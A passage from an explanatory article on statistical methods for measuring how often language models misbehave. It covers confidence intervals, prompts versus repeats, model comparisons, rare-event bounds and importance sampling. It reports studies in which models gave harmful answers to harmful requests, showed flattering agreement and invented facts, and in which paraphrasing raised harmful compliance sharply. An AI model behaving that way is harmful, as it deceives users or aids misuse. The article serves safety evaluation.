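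If the claim concerns only the prompts in the test, pooling makes the interval too wide instead. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues on repeated coding tests, in which the pooled interval was about twice the correct width for the tested problems and about half the correct width for new ones.

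### When bootstrapping helps

*Bootstrapping* replaces the formula with repeated resampling. The evaluator draws n results at random from the n observed results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores forms the interval.

Bootstrapping adds nothing for a simple average. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated, although OpenAI's evaluation software uses it routinely. For three hits in 50, it gives an interval of about 0% to 14%, which is close to the usual formula's interval with the negative part removed. In the small tests that Bowyer and colleagues simulated, bootstrap intervals also contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

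Bootstrapping is useful when a test is large and there is no convenient formula for the interval, as with the median number of rule violations per agent run. With clustered data, the evaluator has to redraw whole clusters, because redrawing single results would treat them as independent. Bootstrapping measures only random error, so if the statistic is biased, the interval will form around the wrong value even in a large test.

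### Hierarchical and mixed models

Evaluators often want a rate for each of several kinds of prompt but have few samples of each. Suppose one kind produced two hits in ten samples, while similar kinds had rates of around 5%. Using only those ten samples gives an estimate of 20%, with a very wide interval. Merging all the kinds would give about 5% and hide any real difference.

A *hierarchical model* treats the rates of the different kinds as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. Suppose one kind has 2 hits in 10 samples, and the other kinds carry as much weight as 20 extra samples with one hit. The estimate for that kind then falls from 20% to 3 in 30, or 10%. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. It moves an estimate a long way towards the overall average if the kind has few samples, but hardly changes it if there are many.

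AISI has published a method and software for this. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that Miller's formulas need more data than is affordable in agent tests, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. They claim that their models stay reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. To reduce the risk from a badly chosen prior, they recommend simulating results from the prior before the analysis and checking that these results look plausible.

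In Luettgau and colleagues' first worked example, the usual formula gives almost the same intervals as their hierarchical model, so the example doesn't show that the formula is overconfident, though they present it that way. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model gave 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. They note that the ordinary standard errors were much narrower, but a standard error is about a quarter of the width of a 95% interval. Extending 1.96 ordinary standard errors on each side of the estimates gives intervals of 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%.

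The two methods differ on the overall score. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate is midway between the scores for the two subjects. Whether the plain average is an overestimate, as Luettgau and colleagues say, depends on the mix of tasks the score is supposed to represent. Two subjects provide very little evidence about how much subjects vary, so the prior strongly affects the uncertainty in the hierarchical overall score.

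Partial pooling is more convincing when there are many groups, such as the questions of a large test. Keller and colleagues at NIST used *generalized linear mixed models* to analyse their 22 models' results on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). A simple version for one language model is:

log( p(i) / (1 − p(i)) ) = a + d(i)

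Here p(i) is the chance of a correct answer to question i, a is the language model's general level, and d(i) is how much easier or harder that question is than usual. Writing the left side as the logarithm of the odds keeps p(i) between 0 and 1. The analyst treats the d(i) as random draws from a common distribution, usually normal.

On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Averaging several attempts per question gave intervals of intermediate width. The mixed models also estimated each question's difficulty, but these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned. NIST suggests using such estimates to find faulty questions.

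The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The questions must be like random draws from the wider population, repeated answers to a question must be independent, and the questions' difficulties must roughly follow the chosen distribution. NIST acknowledges that mixed models assume more than averages do, but says analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. The last assumption is the most doubtful for rare misbehaviour. The concentrated model has two separate groups of prompts, which a single bell curve describes badly. With enough prompts, Miller's method of averaging the repeats doesn't assume any particular distribution of difficulties.

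### Intervals for the spread between prompts

An average rate doesn't show how many prompts are dangerous. An evaluator might instead want the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds 10%, which Jones and colleagues call behavior frequency. The obvious estimate is the share of prompts that produced the behaviour in more than 10% of their repeats, but this can be badly wrong when each prompt is repeated only a few times.

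The scattered model misbehaves 5% of the time on every prompt, so no prompt exceeds the 10% threshold. But with five repeats, about 23% of prompts will produce at least one hit, which is an observed frequency of at least 20%. The evaluator would conclude that nearly a quarter of prompts exceed the threshold. Bootstrapping the prompts would put a narrow interval around this wrong answer.

Ye constructs intervals that avoid the problem. For every possible distribution of probabilities across the prompts, the method calculates how many prompts should have at least one hit, at least two, and so on. It discards the distributions for which these expected counts are too far from the observed counts, judged by the variance that each distribution implies, much as Wilson's method does for a single rate. Ye's interval runs from the smallest to the largest value that the remaining distributions give.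 For a fixed set of prompts, it has at least 95% coverage whatever the true probabilities are.

In Ye's simulations, bootstrap intervals for the obvious estimate contained the right value clearly less often than they should have in 41 of 135 settings. He also drew answers at random from real sets of up to 10,000 stored answers per mathematics problem. In the worst case there, the bootstrap interval contained the right value 0% of the time with 32 repeats per problem, 2% with 128 and 70% with 512, while the new intervals always contained it.

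Ye compared a small reasoning model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, using 128 answers per problem from each model on 1,060 mathematics problems. The original model solved between 57% and 65% of the problems at least half the time, and the further-trained version solved between 67% and 72% at least half the time.

The guarantee comes with wide intervals. In the simulations, the method's underlying check failed in at most 0.2% of draws, although a 95% method is allowed to fail in 5%. An existing approximate method gave narrower intervals in 58 of 105 settings, and Ye's intervals were about twice as wide as that method's for claims about new prompts. The data support only a lower limit on the share of prompts that could ever produce the behaviour, because a prompt that never produced it in 128 repeats may still have a small probability of doing so.

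## How many prompts and repeats does a measurement or a comparison need?

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 answers could send 1,000 different prompts once each, or 100 prompts ten times each. Which plan gives the more precise rate depends on where the variation lies. As in the previous section, B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between repeats of one prompt. For n random prompts with K repeats each, the squared standard error of the estimated rate is:

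SE² = B/n + W/(nK)

More prompts shrink both terms. More repeats shrink only W/(nK), so no number of repeats can bring SE² below B/n.

### New prompts or more repeats?

Miller works through a case in which a prompt's probability of producing the scored result is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6. Sampling two answers per prompt instead of one cuts SE² by 1/3, sampling four cuts it by 1/2, and sampling six cuts it by 5/9. More answers per prompt can't cut it by more than 2/3, which would make a confidence interval about 42% narrower.

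Those gains assume that the extra answers are free. If the evaluator can afford only 1,000 answers in total, every repeat takes the place of a new prompt:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |

The two 5% models from earlier are the extreme cases. The scattered model misbehaves equally often on every prompt, so B is zero and all four plans give a standard error of 0.7 points. For the concentrated model, which always fails on one prompt in twenty, 1,000 prompts also give 0.7 points, but 100 prompts with ten repeats each give 2.2 points. If new prompts are freely available, sending each one once is therefore never less precise than repeating fewer prompts for the same total number of outputs.

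For a claim about a fixed set of prompts, by contrast, only repeats can reduce the error.

### What repeats achieved in a coding test

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variation for 16 models. They used 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and ran each model five times per problem with each of two prompt templates. The site's automatic judge marked all 15,840 programs. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so there was little variation for repeats to average out.

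Repeats can reduce SE² by a factor of at most 1 + W/B. Zhou and colleagues call this limit the variance ceiling, and its median was 1.34 across the 14 models with comparable settings. Even unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the interval by at most about 14% (1 − 1/√1.34) for the median model and 23% for the most variable model.

These percentages may not carry over to other tests. The study used one set of Python problems at a temperature of 0.3, below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in repeated coding tests, and W usually grows with temperature. Most problems were also easy or very hard for a given model, and a test with more problems of middling difficulty would have a higher ceiling. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also measured correct programs, and misbehaviour may not split the same way.

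The share of variance that comes from repeats can depend on what the evaluator scores, even within a single set of outputs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% of the variance in originality to repeats, but 34% of the variance in fluency (how many ideas a model produced).

### When prompts are expensive

Good prompts often cost more than answers, because someone has to write and check them. Suppose each prompt costs c(prompt) and each answer costs c(answer). The evaluator wants the smallest SE² for a fixed total cost of n × (c(prompt) + K × c(answer)). This amounts to minimising (B + W/K) × (c(prompt) + K × c(answer)), and setting the derivative to zero gives:

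best K = √( (W/B) × c(prompt)/c(answer) )

In the coding data, W/B was about 0.28. Repeats would be worthwhile once a new problem took more than about 3.5 times the resources of an answer, and five runs per problem would be best if it took about 88 times. The exact number of runs matters little. If a problem took ten times more resources than that, the best K would be about 16, but stopping at five would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

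Estimating W and B separately requires more than one answer per prompt, and this is a better reason to repeat prompts than precision. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, which is enough to estimate both roughly, and then using the rest of the budget for new problems. Repeats also help to find prompts on which the model fails only occasionally.

### Why a lower temperature is no remedy

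Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove W, although repeats of a prompt do agree more at a low temperature. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of a correct answer is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question the total is 1/4 at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature does not improve precision, and repeating the questions no longer improves it either.

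Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern with real models on CRUXEval, a test of reading program code. The total variation was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from differences between questions at 0.2 and from differences between repeats of the same question at 0.8.

As the software-repair tests showed, a lower temperature can also change the rate. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions between one third and 1, the model is right 67% of the time at temperature 1 and 75% of the time at temperature zero. The distortion can be much worse for rare behaviour. If every prompt has a 2% chance of a bad one-token answer at temperature 1, the model never gives that answer at temperature zero, and the evaluator measures a rate of zero.

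Miller suggests a better way to remove W when the answer is a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities. The evaluator can read the answer's probability directly instead of sampling it. This doesn't work for models that reason at length before answering, or for behaviour that only appears over a whole conversation.

### Variation that repeats miss

Repeats vary only the random draw. The wording of the instructions, the software around the model and the choice of grader stay the same in every run, and any error they introduce stays too. If V is the variance between equally good wordings and the evaluator uses m of them, a simplified formula is:

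SE² = B/n + W/(nK) + V/m

If the evaluator uses only one wording, adding prompts does not reduce V. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated the consequence with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. He replaced the voters with one grader model and one prompt, and treated the average over several graders and prompts as the true value. The usual 95% interval did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result for that one grader and prompt.

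V depends heavily on the test. In Messing's data, wording explained less than 0.5% of the variance on a safety test and 2.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The MMLU figures exclude a fifth wording that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many of its answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%. Messing also cites *Brittlebench* (2026) as finding that changes which preserve a prompt's meaning explain nearly half of the variance in performance.

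Some apparent effects of wording are scoring errors. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, and measured accuracy fell by 72% to 88%. The scoring program read only the first character of each answer, which was now usually the start of a word like "Let" or "First". Searching the same answers for the final choice recovered 94% of the loss on average. Scoring errors did not explain other differences. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied by 3 points across four wordings, and a 7-billion-parameter model's varied by 50.

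The evidence on safety behaviour is mixed. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, using five paraphrases of each. On average, models answered all five safely for 53% of the requests, all five unsafely for 21%, and some safely and some unsafely for 25%. Some of this inconsistency could be ordinary randomness, since even the scattered 5% model from earlier would give mixed results on about 23% of the sets. To attribute the inconsistency to wording, an evaluator also has to repeat each paraphrase and show that answers vary less between repeats than between paraphrases.

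*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) sampled each wording four times. In its scenarios, a model says what it would protect, for example when rain falls on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, none of four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the living subject first. Results on individual prompts could still have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out, so this is stronger evidence for the overall rate than for the result on any one prompt.

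Agents add another source of variation, the *harness*, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs its steps. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals covered only reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. Once he included variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on the same test also differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources.

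The grader can affect a measured rate more than the number of prompts or repeats. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing only the grader's instructions raised one model's measured rate of harmful answers from 13.3% to 37.5%.

An evaluator can't test every set-up, but a small pilot that varies the wording, harness and grader shows which of these matter. Messing calculated that using three prompts and three graders on the safety test would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the original cost. The full design, with five prompts, three graders and eight repeats, cost 120 times the original and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

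### Comparing two models

Rankings of models can be more stable than their rates. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) measured how often 20 models chose one of two defensible options in scenarios about cultural values. Changing the framing of the scenarios moved the shares by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. A comparison under identical conditions can therefore be sound even when neither rate means much by itself.

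The simplest comparison subtracts one rate from the other and combines their standard errors:

SE(difference) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

When both models receive the same prompts, the evaluator can get a more precise result from a *paired* comparison, which means subtracting the scores prompt by prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences. Suppose each model answers the same 1,000 prompts once, and model A misbehaves on 20 and model B on 10. The difference is 1 percentage point, but its uncertainty depends on whether the models fail on the same prompts.

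| Both misbehave | Only A | Only B | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 10 | 0 | 0.4 to 1.6 points | 0.002 |
| 0 prompts | 20 | 10 | −0.1 to 2.1 points | 0.10 |

The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. The p-values here come from McNemar's test, which ignores prompts where the models agree and treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. Ten disagreements that all favour the same model would be very unusual under this assumption, but a 20-to-10 split would not be.

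Pairing helps to the extent that the models fail on the same prompts. If both models misbehave at random on any prompt, their failures rarely coincide and pairing gains almost nothing. When the models already share the same prompts, pairing requires no extra outputs, so there is little reason to leave it out. An evaluator who bootstraps the comparison must resample each prompt together with all the answers that every model gave to it, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out, because resampling each model separately discards the pairing.

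Repeats are worth more in a paired comparison than in a measurement of one model. With K answers per prompt from each model:

SE(difference)² = D/n + (W(A) + W(B))/(nK)

D is the variance between prompts in the gap between the two models' probabilities. Difficulty that both models share cancels out of D, but the randomness in each model's answers does not cancel. In Miller's example, B and W allow repeats to reduce a single score's squared standard error by a factor of up to three. If the probabilities of two such models have a correlation of 0.5, D is 1/12 and the factor rises to five. (Miller gives D as 1/9 in this case, but 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 is 1/12.)

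This explains why Zhou and colleagues found that repeats help little, while Wang found that they help a lot. Wang compared pairs of models on many tests and found that variation between repeats usually exceeded variation between questions. His example is two typical models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test.

| Method | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
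|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, and he didn't adjust for related questions, so the gain for misbehaviour could be smaller.

Even paired comparisons often can't rank models on a small test. In the LeetCode study of 16 models, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs remained unresolved, including those among the top three. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points in coding agents may be noise, because scores varied by at least that much between runs of the same agent.

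### How many samples separate 2% from 1%?

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Evaluators often aim for 80% power at a 5% *significance level*, which means the test would indicate a difference in 5% of cases where none exists.

At that level, the test reports a difference if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the observed gap to pass this threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Setting the true gap δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of samples per model gives:

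n = 7.85 × ( R(A)(1 − R(A)) + R(B)(1 − R(B)) ) / δ²

For rates of 2% and 1%, this is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01², or about 2,300 independent samples per model.

| Rates to tell apart | Samples needed per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 10% and 9% | about 13,500 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

A smaller test will usually miss the difference. With 500 samples per model, the power to tell 2% from 1% is only about 25%, so about three in four evaluators would find no significant difference between a model and another that misbehaves twice as often. The rest would overestimate the difference, because the observed gap has to reach about 1.5 percentage points to be significant and the true gap is 1 point. A result of "no significant difference" from a test of this size is very weak evidence that an update left a model's behaviour unchanged.

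The 2,300 samples must be independent, so repeats of the same prompts may add much less than new prompts would. Pairing can reduce the number needed. If model B fails only on prompts where model A also fails, and both fail on those prompts every time, about 780 shared prompts are enough.

Evaluators can also use the formula to find the smallest difference that a fixed test can detect. On a test with 198 questions, with evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, one answer per question detects a difference of about 13 points with 80% power. Ten answers per question lower this to about 7 points. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, because he calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. Setting D to 1/12 reduces that to about 730, but his example leaves out variation between repeats, which would raise the number, so 1,000 is still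 a sensible minimum.

### Testing many behaviours at once

A developer who compares a new model with the old one on 20 behaviours, testing each at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. A report that mentions only the "significant" behaviour would make a false alarm look like convincing evidence of a real change.

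The free software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes two standard corrections for making many comparisons. *Holm's method* sorts the p-values of m comparisons and compares the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, which suits a public claim that one model is worse than another. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* compares the i-th smallest p-value with 5% × i/m, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported differences to 5%, which suits a search through hundreds of behaviours for ones that deserve a closer look.

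Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published MMLU scores of nine older models, which allow 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without correction, all three would have been significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.03. He had only overall scores and couldn't pair the models' answers, so a paired test might still find some of these gaps significant.

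Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of samples a test needs. Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 samples per model as a single comparison, but about 4,400 if it is one of 20 comparisons and has to pass the strictest threshold, 0.25% (5%/20).

The correction must also count unreported comparisons. According to research Messing cites, Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch, and only the best score became public. Messing estimates that with 27 equally good versions, picking the best score would add about 45 rating points by luck alone if each version had about 160 votes, and about 10 points if each had about 3,500 votes.

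## What can be said about behaviour that is rare or never appeared in the test?

If an evaluator draws 1,000 independent samples and finds no false claims of a search, the estimated rate is zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero too. This doesn't prove that the behaviour never occurs, but the evaluator can use the result to put an upper limit on its rate.

### The rule of three

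If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent samples contain no hits is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a behaviour never appears in n independent outputs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of tests of that size would contain at least one output showing the behaviour.

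| Samples, all without hits | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases in 10 million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580,000 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Zero hits in 1,000 samples are therefore compatible with 30,000 cases in 10 million conversations, though they don't make that number likely. A rate of 0.01%, which would mean 1,000 cases, would also produce zero hits about 90% of the time.

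The rule of three puts the whole 5% error on one side. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% at the upper end, which gives a bound of about 3.7/n, so two evaluators can report different bounds from the same test in which the behaviour never appeared. If the behaviour appears once, the one-sided bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The samples also have to be independent. If the 1,000 samples are ten answers to each of 100 random prompts, and every prompt either always or never produces the behaviour, the upper bound for new prompts is 3% instead of 0.3%.

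### Ten thousand answers to the same request

A single clean answer is very weak evidence even about the prompt that produced it. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on that prompt's elicitation probability.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any tricks to get past refusals. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, and used a grader model to identify the harmful answers.

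| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests that received harmful answers rose from five to about 232. The ranking of models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more once each request had over 1,000 samples.

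The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one in the test, so a model could refuse almost every time and still score 74%.

Some of the increase may come from the change in temperature, because a greedy answer never includes a less likely opening. But the number of flagged requests also kept rising as the researchers drew more samples at the same temperature, which the change can't explain. Grader errors are a more serious worry, since one false alarm per 10,000 safe answers would be enough to flag 63% of the requests. The models are also small and don't reason before answering, so the percentages may not apply to current commercial systems.

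*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used far fewer repeats. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered about 90 prompts on safety and security. With three answers per prompt at temperature zero, their average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With up to 100 answers per prompt, every model had fewer prompts without a failure. This is almost inevitable, because more answers give a model more chances to fail on each prompt.

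Broadwater's failure rates are more informative, and they depend heavily on the definition of failure. These are the figures for two of the models at temperature zero:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N, per 100,000 answers | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

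Broadwater projects incidents after release by multiplying such rates by the expected number of queries, and cautions that the calculation assumes independent answers. Independence matters only for the uncertainty around the expected total. The total itself depends on future prompts resembling the 90 in the test. Gemma's 5,361 harmful answers are for 100,000 prompts of this risky kind, and ordinary traffic would probably produce far fewer.

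Broadwater also found that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests that evaluators could stop sampling at that point. This is reasonable advice for failure rates of several percent but would be bad for rare failures, because an estimate of zero after 50 samples is still compatible with an elicitation probability of 5.8%.

A shorter paper, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), describes the same framework and the same calibration test, so it is not an independent replication. The two papers give different sizes for the main prompt set, which is about 225 in the shorter one. In the calibration test, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main test, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8, so a low temperature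 is not always safer.

### What repeats add when failures are rare

The LeetCode study showed that repeating prompts adds little precision to an average rate, and this is also true when the behaviour is rare. Repeats also have no advantage over new prompts for finding a rare behaviour for the first time. A test of 1,000 random prompts, answered once each, is at least as likely to reveal it as a test of 100 random prompts answered ten times each.

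Sampling the same prompt repeatedly matters when the question is about particular prompts, because an evaluator can't distinguish a rare failure from a far rarer one with a single answer to each prompt. Suppose two prompts each give a clean answer in a test, but the elicitation probability (the chance that a prompt produces a bad answer) is one in 1,000 for the first and one in a billion for the second. If users send each prompt 100,000 times a day, the first produces about 100 bad answers a day and the second about one every 27 years.

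An evaluator can also run out of prompts. Once an evaluator has used every request in a set like the 313 above, the only way to learn more is to sample more responses to the same requests.

### Importance sampling

Direct sampling soon becomes impractical. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average, and an evaluator would need about 3 million samples with no harmful answers to show that the rate was below one in a million.

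*Importance sampling* is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. The evaluator draws samples from a modified version of the model that shows the behaviour much more often, then corrects for the modification by giving each sample a weight:

weight = probability of this output under the original model / probability of this output under the modified model

If the original model gives a certain bad answer with probability 0.00001 and the modified model gives it with probability 0.05, the weight is 0.00001/0.05, or 0.0002, so each appearance of that answer counts as 0.0002 of a hit. This corrects the estimate because the modified model gives the answer 5,000 times as often as the original, and the weight divides each hit by 5,000.

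The estimate is the sum of the weights of all hits, divided by the number of samples. Suppose the modified model shows the behaviour in 250 of 500 samples, and the average weight of those 250 is 0.0002:

estimate = (250 × 0.0002) / 500 = 0.0001

The original model therefore shows the behaviour about once in 10,000 answers. If the evaluator had drawn the 500 samples from the original model instead, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no hits.

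Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request. They modified the models with an internal adjustment that made harmful answers more likely. They report that 500 to 1,000 weighted samples gave estimates similar to those from 10,000 direct samples.

Importance sampling was also tested on flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, neither of which involves harmful requests. On 20 leading questions for each behaviour, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattering agreement, the rarer of the two.

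The evidence is weaker for the very small probabilities where the method would be most useful. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against the 10,000 direct samples, leaving out requests that produced no harmful answers. A request with ten harmful answers in 10,000 has a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%, which is narrow enough for a fair check. With one harmful answer, the interval runs from about 0.0003% to 0.06%, so widely different estimates would fit within it. Some of their published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling in practice.

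### When importance sampling fails

The modified model has to be able to produce every bad output that the original can. If it never produces some kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves that kind out, and nothing in the results shows that it is missing. Angell and colleagues mix the two models so that every output the original can produce remains possible. However, an output that is very unlikely under the mixture can still be absent from 500 samples.

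The two models also have to be similar, or the weights become very uneven. In the example above, suppose 249 of the 250 hits had a weight of 0.00001 and one had a weight of 0.0475. The average weight would still be 0.0002 and the estimate 0.0001, but nearly all of the estimate would come from one output. A second evaluator who did not draw that output would get an estimate about 20 times lower.

Long answers make this worse, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the original model's probability were 1% lower than the modified model's at every token, the weight of a 300-token answer would be about 0.05 instead of 1. Choosing a modified version is a compromise, because a stronger modification produces more hits but makes the weights less even. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose a version for each model, and the chosen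 versions had the lowest errors among those they compared.

The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial systems rarely have. It relies on the grader as much as direct sampling does. Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations, but the weights would then be products over much longer texts, and it is unclear how accurate the estimates would be.

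### Rewording can change a small probability a great deal

Angell and colleagues estimated small probabilities with little compute, which let them examine how much wording matters. They used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

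The worst of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate, so the researchers checked by direct sampling. For each of 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases, which shows that most of the effect is real.

This is compatible with the studies in which wording hardly affected the average rate, since shifts on individual prompts can cancel out. But because of those shifts, a very low probability of compliance with one exact wording is poor evidence that the model will refuse the same request in other words.

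### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A model in public use receives far more prompts than any test contains, and some of them will be more dangerous than the worst prompt in the test. Jones and colleagues try to predict how much more dangerous by forecasting *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. They also forecast two of their measures described earlier, behaviour frequency (the share of prompts above a threshold) and aggregate risk (the chance of at least one bad output).

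Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a bad output, no single prompt looks dangerous, but at least one bad output is almost certain.

The method starts with an estimate of the elicitation probability p of every test prompt, and converts each one into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

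ln(share of prompts with at least this score) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would reach, and reversing the conversion turns that score back into a probability.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of a quarter. On a straight line, it drops by another quarter for every further tenfold increase in prompts.

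| Prompts | −ln p | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which gives a straight line at high scores. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so its main support is how well the forecasts work.

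### How accurate the forecasts were

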